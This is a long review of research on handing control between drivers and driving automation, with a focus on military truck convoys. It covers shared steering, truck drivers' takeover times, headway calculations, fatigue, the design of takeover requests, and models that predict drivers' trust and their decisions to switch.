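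Each driver did this 12 times and tried every kind of assistance. For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds, they had no steering assistance, a lane departure assist or strong lane-keeping, in which the automation kept most of the authority. They then had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in the blind spot. In some versions, the steering wheel also resisted a turn towards that car.

Maggi and colleagues conclude that strategies in which the automation "retained a larger authority share" were more effective when the automation had started the transition. Their evidence is how hard drivers steered against the automation. With strong lane-keeping, drivers' steering effort (torque normalised over time) averaged 100 when the automation had started the transition and 146 when the driver had. With the lane departure assist or no assistance, the averages were 87 and 92, which did not differ significantly.

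Drivers seem to have accepted the automation's guidance when a voice had told them to take over, but they steered against it when they had taken over without a prompt. They did not necessarily drive better after the prompt. Steering needed more small, rapid corrections after transitions that the automation had started, which Maggi and colleagues attribute to the automation making up for drivers' poor control. When strong lane-keeping then ended suddenly, half of the drivers wandered more in their lane, perhaps because they thought the automation was still in control.

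The researchers also conclude that taking authority from drivers who had started the transition harmed their performance and comfort. The extra steering effort supports the claim about performance, but the evidence on comfort is weaker. Average comfort was 6.4 out of 10 when drivers started the transition and 6.7 when the automation did, and this difference could easily be chance. Mental workload was slightly higher when drivers started it, at 4.8 compared with 4.4 (p = 0.049). When drivers started the transition, they were also following an instruction to take over after 280 searches, so they had not really decided for themselves.

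Drivers crashed less often during the lane change when they had been back at the wheel for longer. The crash rate after 15 seconds was 50% lower than after 2 seconds and 32.5% lower than after 7. Because these figures compare waiting times rather than ways of handing back control, they support giving drivers longer before a difficult manoeuvre, whether or not the automation releases the steering gradually.

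A transfer could also follow the driver's performance instead of a fixed schedule. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) describes a design that adjusts the driver's and the automation's shares of control according to how well the driver is steering. In simulated lane changes, it kept the car closer to its path and more stable than conventional transfers did. Its developers have not yet tested it with human drivers.

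### How a handover feels when the vehicle decides

A sense of agency is the feeling of initiating and controlling an action. Even light assistance can weaken it. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* reviews an experiment in which automation intervened only when the car was leaving the road, and drivers still reported significantly less agency than in manual driving.

When the vehicle decides on a handover, the driver chooses neither the moment nor the reason, which could further weaken their sense of agency. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) studies such transitions with 33 participants, and treats agency separately from perceived danger, trust and agreement with the vehicle's decision. This separation is useful because a driver may agree that the automation was right to return control before a junction yet feel that the change happened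 to them, or may disagree with the decision and still feel fully in control.

Drivers' sense of control also does not always match how much control they have. In the experiment by Maggi and colleagues, drivers rated their steering authority at 5.1 out of 7 on average, and the rating did not change significantly with the strategy, even when the automation had most of the authority. George and colleagues found that drivers who reacted later to a failure tended to report more control. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like the driver's own work.

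The drivers in that experiment rated the shared wheel higher than the switch for control, cooperation and trust, although these comparisons were exploratory. They felt about equally responsible with both. They were more likely to say that the automation understood them when its torque conflicted less with theirs. But the automation was following a recorded path regardless of their intentions, so a smooth wheel can give drivers a false impression of being understood. A soldier with that impression might expect the truck to know why they are steering off the trail.

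The agency experiment closest to convoy driving tested automatic braking. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) had a vehicle cut in front of the driver and slow down. The automation began to brake 100 milliseconds later, which was much what the driver intended to do anyway. This reduced the usual conflict between driving well and feeling in control. Follower trucks often need to brake in the same way, so automatic braking may bother their drivers less than a motor that steers round an obstacle on the side they didn't choose.

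### What a convoy would change

A short headway makes it riskier to hand a driver the pedals all at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, consider platoons with headways as short as 0.5 seconds. A driver who suddenly has control at that distance may feel unsafe and brake hard, endangering the vehicle behind. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the blending formula to acceleration. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the automation calls for 1 m/s² and the driver's share is 0.3, the vehicle brakes at:

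0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 m/s²

Reducing the driver's braking protects the vehicle behind if the driver has overreacted. But if the driver has seen a pedestrian whom the sensors missed, it removes more than half of the braking needed to avoid hitting the pedestrian. A safer rule would let the automation add to the driver's braking but never reduce it, and would keep enough distance behind each vehicle for it to brake that hard safely.

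In calculations with modelled drivers, the platoon stayed string stable only while the human share of control was below 32.7%. A takeover ends with the driver's share at 100%, so the vehicle should widen its gap or leave the platoon before then. Military trucks hundreds of metres apart have much less need to do this, because their drivers could take over the pedals at once without forcing the next truck to brake.

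On a clear trail, the driver and the automation both follow the lead vehicle's path, so they should rarely steer differently. But if something has blocked the trail since the leader passed and the automation misses it, the automation will keep pulling towards the trail, and therefore towards the obstacle. A driver using a shared wheel has to steer against the motor all the way round the obstacle. A switch is better for that manoeuvre, provided the automation stays off until the driver chooses to rejoin the trail.

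Sharing the steering has an advantage over a switch when the leader's tracks mark a lane cleared of mines. A driver who switches the automation off and drifts a metre sideways could set off a mine, whereas a firm motor would resist the drift. Designers could combine the two by using haptic shared control for ordinary driving and adding a button that releases the motor completely. None of these experiments tested that combination, and an army would need to find out whether drivers under fire can remember which mode is on.

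## How quickly can a driver in a following truck take back control?

Professional truck drivers in simulators took back control in about 2.5 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 5.5 seconds when they had been holding a tablet. They had practised, and they could respond whenever they felt ready. Those times are short enough for a planned handover, such as leaving a platoon before a motorway exit, but far too long if the truck 11 metres ahead brakes hard.

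### From the signal to steady driving

A soldier in a follower truck may be reading a message on a tablet when the automation issues a takeover request. The soldier has to notice the signal, look up at the road, put the tablet down, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They also have to understand what is happening outside, decide what to do, act, and settle the truck into steady driving. These stages overlap, and the soldier may grab the wheel by reflex before understanding what is happening on the road.

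A takeover request can draw the driver's eyes to the instruments rather than the road. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. In manual driving, they looked mainly at the road. When the automation was driving, they looked for long periods at a tablet that showed its status, although they had no other task. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pipkorn and others (2024), in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road in manual driving and 41% in automated driving. When those drivers received a takeover request, the share of their gaze on the instruments temporarily rose to 40%. A request that appears only on the dashboard may therefore draw the driver's eyes away from the road.

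Understanding the scene can take much longer than reaching the wheel. In *Taking Back the Wheel*, a doctoral thesis on takeovers in cars and trucks, Zhang (2021) cites an experiment in which people watching traffic videos needed up to 20 seconds to understand the situation well. The thesis also includes a review of 129 takeover studies, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 20 seconds. Times depended most on urgency, whether drivers were holding a device, and whether they had faced the situation before. Only three of the studies involved trucks.

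### Truck drivers leaving a platoon

At the Dutch research organisation TNO, Zhang, Wilschut, Willemsen and Martens ran one of the few experiments with professional truck drivers. Twenty-two drivers sat in a truck cab on a moving platform and followed a lead truck at 80 km/h with a headway of 0.8 seconds, or about 18 metres. Automation controlled speed and steering. In one drive they watched the road for four minutes. In others they used a hand-held tablet or kept their eyes closed for eight minutes. A text message and a sound then prompted them to take over, which they did by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

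Zhang divides the response into perception time, from the request to the first hand movement, and movement time, from that movement to the button press. The table gives averages in seconds.

| Before the request | Perception time | Movement time | Total | Fastest and slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 | 1.67 | 2.45 | 1.75 to 3.80 |
| Using a hand-held tablet | 0.91 | 4.61 | 5.53 | 3.62 to 8.54 |
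| Eyes closed | 1.89 | 3.53 | 5.42 | 2.19 to 11.31 |

Drivers took back control in 4.45 seconds on average across all three conditions, and within 8.5 seconds in 95% of the drives. Drivers with a tablet noticed the request almost as quickly as those watching the road, but took over more slowly because they had to put the tablet away. Two of them also had to put on or take off their glasses. Six drivers who had leaned back with their eyes closed had to adjust their seats first, and their movement time averaged 5.7 seconds.

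TNO repeated the experiment with another group of professional drivers, 22 of whom provided usable data. This time the drivers searched for upward-pointing arrows on a tablet mounted on the centre console. They took back control 2.8 seconds sooner than the drivers who had held a tablet, almost entirely because their hands were free. The comparison is imperfect because the drivers and the task were different and the automated drive was shorter. But experiments in cars have also found that holding a device delays takeovers, so an army that lets follower drivers read maps or messages should mount the screen in the cab.

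Results from cars may not apply exactly to trucks. Zhang compared the first truck experiment with an almost identical one in which 18 car drivers followed another car at 100 km/h. The two groups took a similar time to take over, but the car drivers then pressed the accelerator within 1.5 seconds, while the truck drivers waited about 5 to 8 seconds, depending on what they had been doing. During this delay the trucks coasted and fell back from the vehicle ahead. The cars' higher speed and the truck drivers' training may each explain part of the difference.

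### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

Drivers pressed the button when they felt ready to take over, and the TNO experiments tested whether they were ready. In some drives, the lead truck braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds shortly after the takeover. In the first experiment, it braked three seconds after the button press. All the drivers avoided a collision, and on average they braked 1.07 seconds after the lead truck's brake lights came on.

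In the second experiment, the lead truck braked as soon as the driver pressed the button. One driver, who had been sitting with eyes closed, reacted late and ran into it. Average braking times after eyes-closed drives (1.19 seconds) and after drives spent watching the road (1.09 seconds) did not differ significantly, so this problem was not visible in the averages.

Steering also took time to recover. In the first experiment, the trucks wandered most in their lane during the first 10 seconds after the takeover and settled within 20. If a truck checks only for a hand on the wheel before returning control, it will sometimes do so before the driver can drive it well.

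A camera could check whether the driver has looked at the road, but this would not show that the driver is ready to take back control either. Zhang cites research on real roads by Victor and others (2018), which suggests that drivers may fail to act even when they have been warned and are looking at the road.

### How much time the headway gives

At 80 km/h a truck covers 22.2 metres a second, so a headway of 0.5 seconds is about 11 metres and a headway of 2 seconds is about 44 metres. Suppose the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower keeps its speed. After t seconds, the gap has shrunk by:

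½ × 6 × t² = 3t²

If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² from about 80 km/h and the follower keeps its speed, the follower closes an 11-metre gap in about 1.9 seconds (3t² = 11.1). With a 44-metre gap, the leader stops after 3.7 seconds, having travelled 41 metres, and the follower reaches it after about 3.85 seconds.

The driver has to act well before contact, because the truck needs room to slow down. If both trucks brake equally hard from the same speed, their braking distances are equal, and the gap only has to cover the distance the follower travels before it starts to brake. The longest delay that avoids a collision therefore equals the headway in seconds.

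| Headway | Gap at 80 km/h | Contact if the follower never brakes | Latest start of equal braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 7 m | 1.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.5 s | 11 m | 1.9 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.8 s | 18 m | 2.4 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 s | 44 m | 3.85 s | 2 s |
| 4.5 s | 100 m | 6.35 s | 4.5 s |

Trucks rarely brake equally hard, because their loads, tyres and brakes differ. If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs another 8 metres to stop. At a headway of half a second, the driver then has 0.13 seconds to react.

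Drivers in the first TNO experiment started braking after 1.07 seconds on average. With a half-second headway, a driver who responded that late would still hit the leader, at a closing speed of about 23 km/h. The crash would be less severe than if the following truck did not brake at all, which would make the closing speed about 42 km/h.

### Emergencies that a driver cannot cover

Drivers can respond faster than the TNO takeover times when they have to. In Japanese truck-platoon experiments that Zhang describes, drivers followed at 80 km/h with a headway of 0.45 seconds. They were told to brake as soon as the lead truck's brake lights came on, and did so in about 0.6 seconds. This was longer than the headway, so they could avoid a collision only if their truck braked harder than the leader. If the leader braked at 6 m/s², the follower would need about 6.5 m/s². Unlike a driver three hours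 into a supply run, these drivers also knew that an emergency was coming.

At the end of the first TNO experiment, the same 22 drivers faced a more surprising event. They were told to watch the traffic while following at a headway of only 0.3 seconds. After about five minutes, the automation returned control with a warning, and the lead truck swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary vehicle. The vehicle was 200 metres from where the warning began, or nine seconds of travel at 80 km/h, although Zhang gives the time to collision as about 6.5 seconds. All the drivers avoided it. Those behind an ordinary truck began to brake or steer after 2.7 seconds on average.

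Twelve of the drivers followed a truck with a simulated screen on its back that showed the road ahead. They spent 73% of the time looking through the windscreen, compared with 62% for the others, and those who stayed in their lane braked more gently. But they did not respond any sooner, taking 2.9 seconds on average.

These drivers had time to respond because the obstacle was far away. If the lead truck had braked at 6 m/s² instead of swerving, the follower would have reached it after 1.5 seconds, before the average driver had done anything. At headways below about a second, automatic braking therefore has to respond when the leader brakes hard, when another vehicle cuts into the gap, or when the radio link between the trucks fails just as the leader slows. It also has to stay active until the driver's foot has reached the brake.

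At a headway of 2 seconds, an alert driver with a foot near the brake could often stop in time, but a driver holding a tablet could not. With 100 metres between trucks, a driver watching the road has about two seconds to spare, based on TNO's average takeover time. Tablet users took 5.5 seconds on average, which would still be too long.

A truck has to stop for a crater on the trail within the distance at which somebody notices it, so wide spacing between trucks does not help. At 40 km/h, a driver who needs 2.45 seconds to take over travels 27 metres before braking and, on a good surface, another 10 metres to stop. If the sensors miss the crater, there will be no takeover request, and a driver reading a tablet may not look up.

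### What a longer drive does to the driver

The automated parts of the TNO drives lasted eight minutes at most, whereas a military haul can last most of a day. A Swedish simulator experiment gives some idea of the effects of longer periods. Twenty-four truck drivers each completed three 45-minute drives at about 82 km/h. They used ordinary cruise control in one drive. In another, automation kept them 10 metres behind a lead truck while they steered, and in the remaining drive it also steered.

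Drivers rated themselves 1.4 points sleepier on a nine-point scale when the automation did everything than when they used cruise control. Sleepiness also rose during each drive, but the conditions may have contributed as well as the time, because traffic grew heavier and fog appeared in the same order every time.

Drivers who steered for themselves in the convoy still became sleepier than with cruise control, though less so than when the automation also steered. Workload tended to be highest in this arrangement. Drivers also wandered more in their lane than with cruise control and made about eight more steering corrections a minute. A truck 10 metres ahead blocks most of the view, which could explain both the extra steering and some of the sleepiness. Drivers using cruise control had no truck directly in front of them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect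 of following so closely. It also did not measure how quickly sleepy drivers could take over.

In the two TNO experiments, every takeover longer than about 8.6 seconds came from a driver who had their eyes closed and seemed to have fallen asleep. The longest took 13.3 seconds. These drivers had rested for only a few minutes, and someone in deep sleep would probably need longer. A sleeping soldier therefore cannot be the backup for automation that may require a takeover within seconds. Zhang recommends allowing sleep only where the system can drive reliably for a long period.

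### Designing the request

It is hard to say how much warning drivers need before taking back control. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, Du, Yang and Zhou (2020) gave 102 students either 4 or 7 seconds' warning in a car simulator. With 4 seconds, the students blinked less and their skin conductance rose more sharply, which suggests greater stress. Du and colleagues do not report how well the students drove, so their results cannot show that 7 seconds is enough. Zhang cites another car experiment in which drivers given 7 seconds' warning checked their mirrors less and swerved more riskily than people who had driven manually throughout.

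When a takeover is predictable well in advance, the vehicle can split the request into stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a car simulator experiment in which 32 people approached motorway exits. Some requests came all at once, while others gave information first, then a warning, then a command to take over. With the staged requests, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, and they reported more trust and less mental workload. People who responded only after the command were among those who benefited most, so the earlier messages may have helped them prepare before they visibly reacted.

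A vehicle can also prompt the driver to watch the road without requesting a takeover. Zhang and colleagues tested these monitoring requests in a simulated car that drove towards pedestrian crossings. The car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before reaching a crossing, then a takeover request at 5 seconds only if a pedestrian stepped into the road. All drivers stopped using their tablets and looked up after a monitoring request, and some also put their hands on the wheel. When a takeover request followed, they responded sooner and kept a larger safety margin than with a takeover request alone.

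Monitoring requests, which tell drivers to watch the road, had two weaknesses. After several that did not lead to a takeover, drivers were less likely to get their hands and feet ready, and they were slower when they did have to take over. Drivers also came to depend on the takeover request. When the car issued a monitoring request but then failed to request a takeover for a pedestrian, they did significantly worse, apparently because they were waiting for the second signal. A follower truck could use monitoring requests before villages and junctions, but soldiers would need training to brake for a hazard they can see, even if the truck has not requested a takeover.

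### When no warning comes

Automation may also fail without issuing any request. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Level 3 car that began to tailgate. The car normally kept a safety margin of more than 7 seconds to the car ahead, but the researchers reduced this to 3.5 seconds after two to four minutes. In half of the drives, a message told the driver to brake when the lead car slowed and the margin fell below 5 seconds. In the other half, drivers had to notice the problem themselves.

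In UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, the probability of a collision was 6% with the warning and up to 52% without it. However, drivers had practised responding to the warning but not spotting tailgating. They also used a desktop-style simulator, where distances are harder to judge than on a road.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues analysed trust ratings from 50 of their 72 participants. Average trust was 4.66 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the experiment to 28% afterwards. Everyone experienced failures both with and without warnings, so the overall fall in trust does not show how much the missing warnings contributed.

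Tailgating would be even harder to notice in a close platoon, where following at 11 metres is normal. Few drivers could tell by eye that the gap had shrunk to 8 metres, and any who did would have very little time to react. The truck therefore needs a separate system that monitors the gap and can apply the brakes even if the main following system has failed.

### Preparing for a planned handover

Zhang recommends that a truck about to leave a platoon widen its gap to a safe headway before it signals the driver to take over. Widening the gap from 0.5 to 2 seconds at 80 km/h requires another 33 metres, which takes about 24 seconds if the truck slows by 5 km/h. Allowing 8.5 seconds for the driver to respond and 20 seconds for the steering to settle brings the total to about 53 seconds, so the truck should start widening the gap more than a kilometre before the exit.

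Without this help, drivers open the gap slowly. In the first TNO experiment, the gap kept growing for about a minute and a half after the takeover, until the headway reached about 2.7 seconds. In the second, drivers who had been watching the road or using the tablet were still closer to the lead truck after two minutes than they had been in ordinary manual driving. The difference was largest for those who had watched the road, perhaps because they had got used to seeing a truck so close.

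*Carryover Effects of Highly Automated Convoy Driving on Subsequent Manual Driving Performance* (Skottke, Debus and colleagues, 2014) found that people kept shorter headways after leaving an automated convoy in a simulator. According to Zhang, the effect lasted for about 10 km, or six minutes. Zhang also describes a test on public roads in which truck drivers' headways did not differ significantly before and after platooning. Surrounding traffic may have influenced those headways, so the strength of the effect outside a simulator is uncertain. A display that shows the current headway for the first few minutes after the driver takes back control would be a cheap precaution.

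SWOV, a Dutch road-safety institute, recommends approving only interfaces that bring the driver's attention back to the road just before a planned transition. It also recommends allowing highly automated vehicles only if their fail-safe systems can handle all traffic and weather on the roads where they drive themselves, because otherwise abrupt handovers are unavoidable.

Drivers will sometimes fail to respond to even a well-designed takeover request, so the truck needs a safe alternative. If the leader is staying on a road that the automation can handle, the follower can miss its exit and keep following. Otherwise it has to slow down and stop somewhere safe, with enough warning for the trucks behind.

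## Can a vehicle anticipate a poor switching decision and correct it?

A takeover request helps only when the software has detected that it needs the driver. It doesn't help a driver who trusts the automation on a bend it handles badly, or who takes over on a clear road where the automation would have driven better. A vehicle that could predict such a decision might prevent it by giving the driver information or a nudge, which is a prompt that makes one choice more likely but leaves the driver free to make the other. Army researchers report doing this in a simulator. The evidence that a vehicle can infer a driver's trust from bodily signals is much weaker than it appears from the headline scores.

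### The loop

Drnec and colleagues list three things that a system needs in order to manage switching. It needs to know what this driver and this automation can each do in the current conditions, to predict the driver's next move early enough to act on it, and to have a way of influencing the decision. In a truck, the software would repeat four steps for every stretch of road:

1. Estimate how well the driver and the automation would each handle the next stretch.
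2. Predict whether the driver will switch.
3. Compare the likely consequences of that choice with those of the alternative.
4. Inform or nudge the driver if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the interruption.

Suppose a follower truck is approaching a windy bend with the automation on. On a scoring system like the one in the Army's convoy simulator, the software expects the automation to lose 2 points on the bend and the driver to lose 0.5. It also predicts an 80% chance that the driver will leave the automation on. The expected loss is:

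0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 points

A message that the automation drifts in crosswinds might reduce the driver's chance of leaving it on from 80% to 40%, though the distraction would add 0.1 points of loss. The expected loss would then be 1.2 points, so the message is worth sending. If the driver had only a 10% chance of leaving the automation on, a message that halved it would prevent 0.075 points of loss, less than the distraction would add. Without a prediction of what the driver will do, the software would have to send the message to everyone.

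Establishing what people and automated systems can do seems harder in a convoy than Drnec and colleagues suggest. They consider it relatively trivial and expect the prediction to be the hardest part. But the automation's performance on the next stretch depends partly on obstacles its sensors may miss, like the traffic cones at Fort Bliss, and software cannot allow for a particular cone it has not detected. A follower does have one advantage over a car driving alone, because the truck ahead could report how its automation handled the same bend a few seconds earlier.

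### A simple model of trust and reliance

To predict switching, the software needs a model of the driver. A very simple one has two parts. Trust moves towards the performance that the driver observes:

new T = T + r × (P − T)

T is the driver's trust in the automation and P is how well it drove on the last stretch, both from 0 to 1. The learning rate r sets how far one stretch changes the driver's mind. The chance that the driver relies on the automation for the next stretch then depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence:

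chance of reliance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (T − C)))

C is the driver's confidence in their own manual driving, also from 0 to 1, and s is how sharply the driver responds to the difference between trust and confidence. The number e is about 2.718. When trust equals confidence, the chance is 50%.

In this invented example, T starts at 0.6, C is 0.5, r is 0.3 and s is 10. The automation drives the first stretch perfectly, then drifts badly on the next two.

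| Before stretch | Trust | Chance of reliance | Performance the driver then observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 65% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 39% | |

If the fourth stretch is sheltered from the wind and the automation would handle it well, this driver will probably make a poor decision and steer by hand. A less confident driver, with C at 0.3, would trust the automation just as much but have an 82% chance of leaving it on.

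The table is for a driver who left the automation on for the first three stretches. A driver who switches it off no longer sees how it performs, so in this model their trust stays low even after the wind drops. A message that the crosswind has ended could give them a reason to try the automation again.

Real people probably do not adjust their trust by a fixed fraction of the error. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) proposes that outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out, also affects the adjustment. In a truck, the same half-metre drift might reduce trust in the automation much more if it ended with a scrape against a barrier. The paper also proposes a contrast effect. Its example is a clinical decision system that correctly diagnoses two cases, one of which a doctor misdiagnosed, and the question is whether both diagnoses would raise trust equally.

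### A model fitted to individual drivers

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) fits a different model to data from 16 people who drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city. They could switch the automation on or off. Construction zones with workers sometimes forced the car to merge left. At some intersections, the simulation paused and the participants rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100. The automation never made an error, but the researchers did not tell the participants that it wouldn't.

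The model updates trust every second:

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

Here k is the time in seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The parameter a is the share of current trust that carries over to the next second, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a constant that accounts for steady trends. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The model predicts that the automation will be on if at least one of three conditions holds: trust is above the driver's personal threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold.

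With invented values of 0.98 for a, −0.006 for b and 0.014 for c, trust settles at 0.70 outside construction zones and falls towards 0.40 inside one. If the driver's threshold is 0.55, trust drops below it after 35 seconds in the zone, and the model predicts a takeover unless low perceived risk or high workload keeps the automation on.

Jeevanandam and Jain's model bases trust on where the automation drove, rather than on how well it drove, as the simple model does. An experiment with flawless automation could not show how errors change trust. Their model also has no term for self-confidence, although the researchers asked participants to rate their own ability before the main drive. A high trust threshold may partly represent self-confidence, but the threshold is fixed, while a driver's confidence may fall as they tire. Jeevanandam and Jain list an earlier model by Gao and Lee (2006) that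 combined trust with self-confidence, though not for driving.

Their model does include workload and perceived risk, two reasons for switching that the simple one omits. Workload affected predicted reliance for only one participant, which the researchers attributed to the lack of a second task. Workload would probably matter more for a soldier who also has to operate a radio.

For 13 of the 16 participants, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. The researchers had fitted the model to the same drives, which makes this result less impressive. Three of those 13 fitted models never predicted a switch. Two of these three were right 100% of the time because the participants stayed in one mode throughout the part of the drive that the researchers analysed. A model that never predicts a switch cannot help a vehicle catch a decision to switch, even if it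 is usually right about the mode.

Jeevanandam and Jain also ran a harder test on the seven participants whom the model fitted best. They fitted the model to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four participants but fell to 67%, 41% and 36% for the others. For one of the four, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half after being fitted to about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings.

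Even an imperfect model could help the vehicle decide how much warning to give. Jeevanandam and Jain compare a driver whose trust is 0.9 and threshold 0.3 with one whose trust is 0.5 and threshold 0.4. They recommend giving the more trusting driver a longer warning before a difficult stretch, because drivers who trust automation too much tend to take over badly. This use of the model isn't meant to change the driver's mind, so a wrong prediction does little harm beyond making a message early or late.

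### From managing trust to predicting decisions

In the typical fitted model, trust changed more slowly than workload or perceived risk. If that is true of drivers generally, a trust rating will rarely explain why someone takes over at one moment rather than another.

Metcalfe, Marathe and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked on the Army's convoy experiment, turned away from calibrating trust for a related reason. In *Building a framework to manage trust in automation*, they argue that trying to improve performance by calibrating trust had not produced a solution that works across different systems. They therefore concentrated on what people do with automation and on the decisions that come before those actions.

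Metcalfe and colleagues ran two experiments in which people used driving automation in a full-motion simulator. They built a predictor that used both behaviour and bodily signals, and placed it inside a control system that took account of the consequences of a person's choices. They report that they could anticipate particular decisions about the automation and influence people towards better ones while those people were driving.

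This is the closest thing to a working version of the loop, but it only shows that the idea is possible. The paper's abstract gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy or for any improvement in driving. Better switching decisions do not guarantee better driving, because a driver who takes over at the right moment may still do it clumsily.

A system that both predicts and influences decisions is also hard to evaluate. If the software predicts a needless takeover and nudges the driver, who then leaves the automation on, the nudge may have worked or the prediction may have been wrong. Researchers can separate the two by withholding the nudge after a random half of these predictions. The cases without a nudge show how often the predictions were right, and comparing the two halves shows how much the nudge affected drivers' decisions.

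### How early can a vehicle know?

The vehicle has to predict a poor switching decision early enough for the driver to reconsider. Drnec and colleagues reviewed bodily signs of decision-making, looking for one that appears early enough. When something prompts a decision, skin conductance rises and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, falls. Electrodes on the scalp can also pick up changes linked to the decision itself, but many of these come only a few hundred milliseconds before the person acts. That is too little time to read a message, and a truck at 40 km/h travels about 3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

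Researchers have used brain scans to detect some choices up to 7 seconds before people were aware of making them, but these were choices with nothing at stake, such as whether to press a left or right button. In another experiment, researchers used electrodes implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients to predict whether they would turn left or right at an intersection in a driving task. An army could not use either method on its drivers, because the first requires them to lie still in a scanner and the second requires brain implants.

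Road features allow much earlier prediction. Gremillion and colleagues found that course features largely influenced when people used the automation in the Army's simulator. Software with a map and a record of where earlier drivers had switched could predict a likely takeover at a bend a minute in advance, without attaching anything to the driver. Bodily signals would then be useful only for detecting what the map leaves out, such as a driver being unusually nervous that day. Tests of a predictor based on bodily signals should therefore check whether it outperforms one that uses only the road.

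### Reading trust from the body

In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) tried to predict trust, the attitude that Metcalfe and colleagues had set aside. They recruited 74 students and analysed data from 59, excluding 15 because of sensor or simulator faults. The students played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car and faced eight events in which they might have to take over. Every 25 seconds, they rated their trust from 0 to 10 on a screen.

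One group received eight correct takeover requests. In a second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and in a third, the car missed four of the eight hazards. Average trust was 7.97 with correct requests, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with misses. Because false alarms had not significantly reduced trust, the researchers left that group out of the prediction model.

Sensors recorded skin conductance at the foot, pulse at the ear lobe and eye movements. The researchers used the 25 seconds of data before each rating to predict whether the rating would be 5 or higher, which they counted as trust. Their best model combined many decision trees and had an F1 score of 89.1%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's "trust" predictions that were correct, with recall, the share of actual trust ratings that the model identified.

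That score is high mainly because most of the ratings counted as trust. A program that ignored the sensors and always predicted trust would score 87.8%. The table compares the two approaches, and its last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Ayoub and colleagues report.

| Ratings and method | Accuracy | F1 score | Low-trust ratings recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings (1,745 trust, 484 low trust), model | 81.6% | 89.1% | About 31% |
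| All ratings, always predicting trust | 78.3% | 87.8% | 0% |
| Equal numbers (484 of each), model | 74.8% | 75.9% | About 70% |
| Equal numbers, always predicting trust | 50% | 66.7% | 0% |

The results with equal numbers show that the sensor data carried some information about trust. But the model with the headline score missed more than two-thirds of the low-trust moments, when a driver is most likely to reject automation needlessly. The version trained on equal numbers found more of them but misclassified about 20% of the trust ratings. If its error rates stayed the same with the original mix of ratings, about half of its low-trust alerts would be wrong.

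It is also unclear whether the model detected trust or something that accompanied it. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that their heart rate variability results may reflect a lower workload in the group with missed hazards, where the car issued fewer takeover requests. Higher skin conductance went with higher trust, contrary to an earlier experiment with text chat, and they suggest that the more trusting group may have enjoyed Tetris more. A soldier's skin conductance could also rise for reasons unrelated to trust, such as an ambush, a steep drop beside the road or an argument on the radio.

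Ayoub and colleagues accept that the model must improve before anyone can use it on the road. They propose starting with a general model and adapting it to each driver. This could account for people whose hearts normally beat faster, but it would not separate fear of the automation from fear of other things. To do that, researchers would have to vary workload and danger independently of how well the automation drives, then check whether the model still tracked trust.

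More recent experiments are also small and have had trouble collecting data. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles* describes a simulator experiment with 13 people. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used pupil size and eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover to predict how quickly drivers would respond, but they could analyse only 108 of 168 trials. If a truck's sensors failed as often, the software would have no usable reading for more than a third of takeovers, and vibration, dust and helmets would make the problem worse.

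### Showing drivers what the vehicle has detected

A vehicle can influence switching decisions without predicting them. In *With a Little Help From My Car*, showing drivers what the car had detected reduced disengagements without slowing takeovers, and the car didn't need to estimate trust. Drivers who can see that the vehicle has detected a cyclist have one less reason to take over, and those who would have left the automation on anyway can ignore the display.

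The unchanged takeover time does not show that the disengagements that disappeared were unnecessary, because a driver can respond quickly in every takeover they make and still miss one they should have made. To check, researchers would have to count the hazards the automation mishandled and compare how often drivers intervened with and without the display.

The display is most likely to mislead when the vehicle misperceives the road. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *From Awareness to Intent*, with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that kept driving despite its error and issued no takeover request. Projections in the driver's view showed what the system had detected, what it planned to do, or both, by day and by night. For a soldier, the planned path may be more useful than the detected objects. If the vehicle misses a crater, a path drawn straight through it is an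 obvious error, whereas a display of detected objects leaves the driver to notice that the crater is unmarked.

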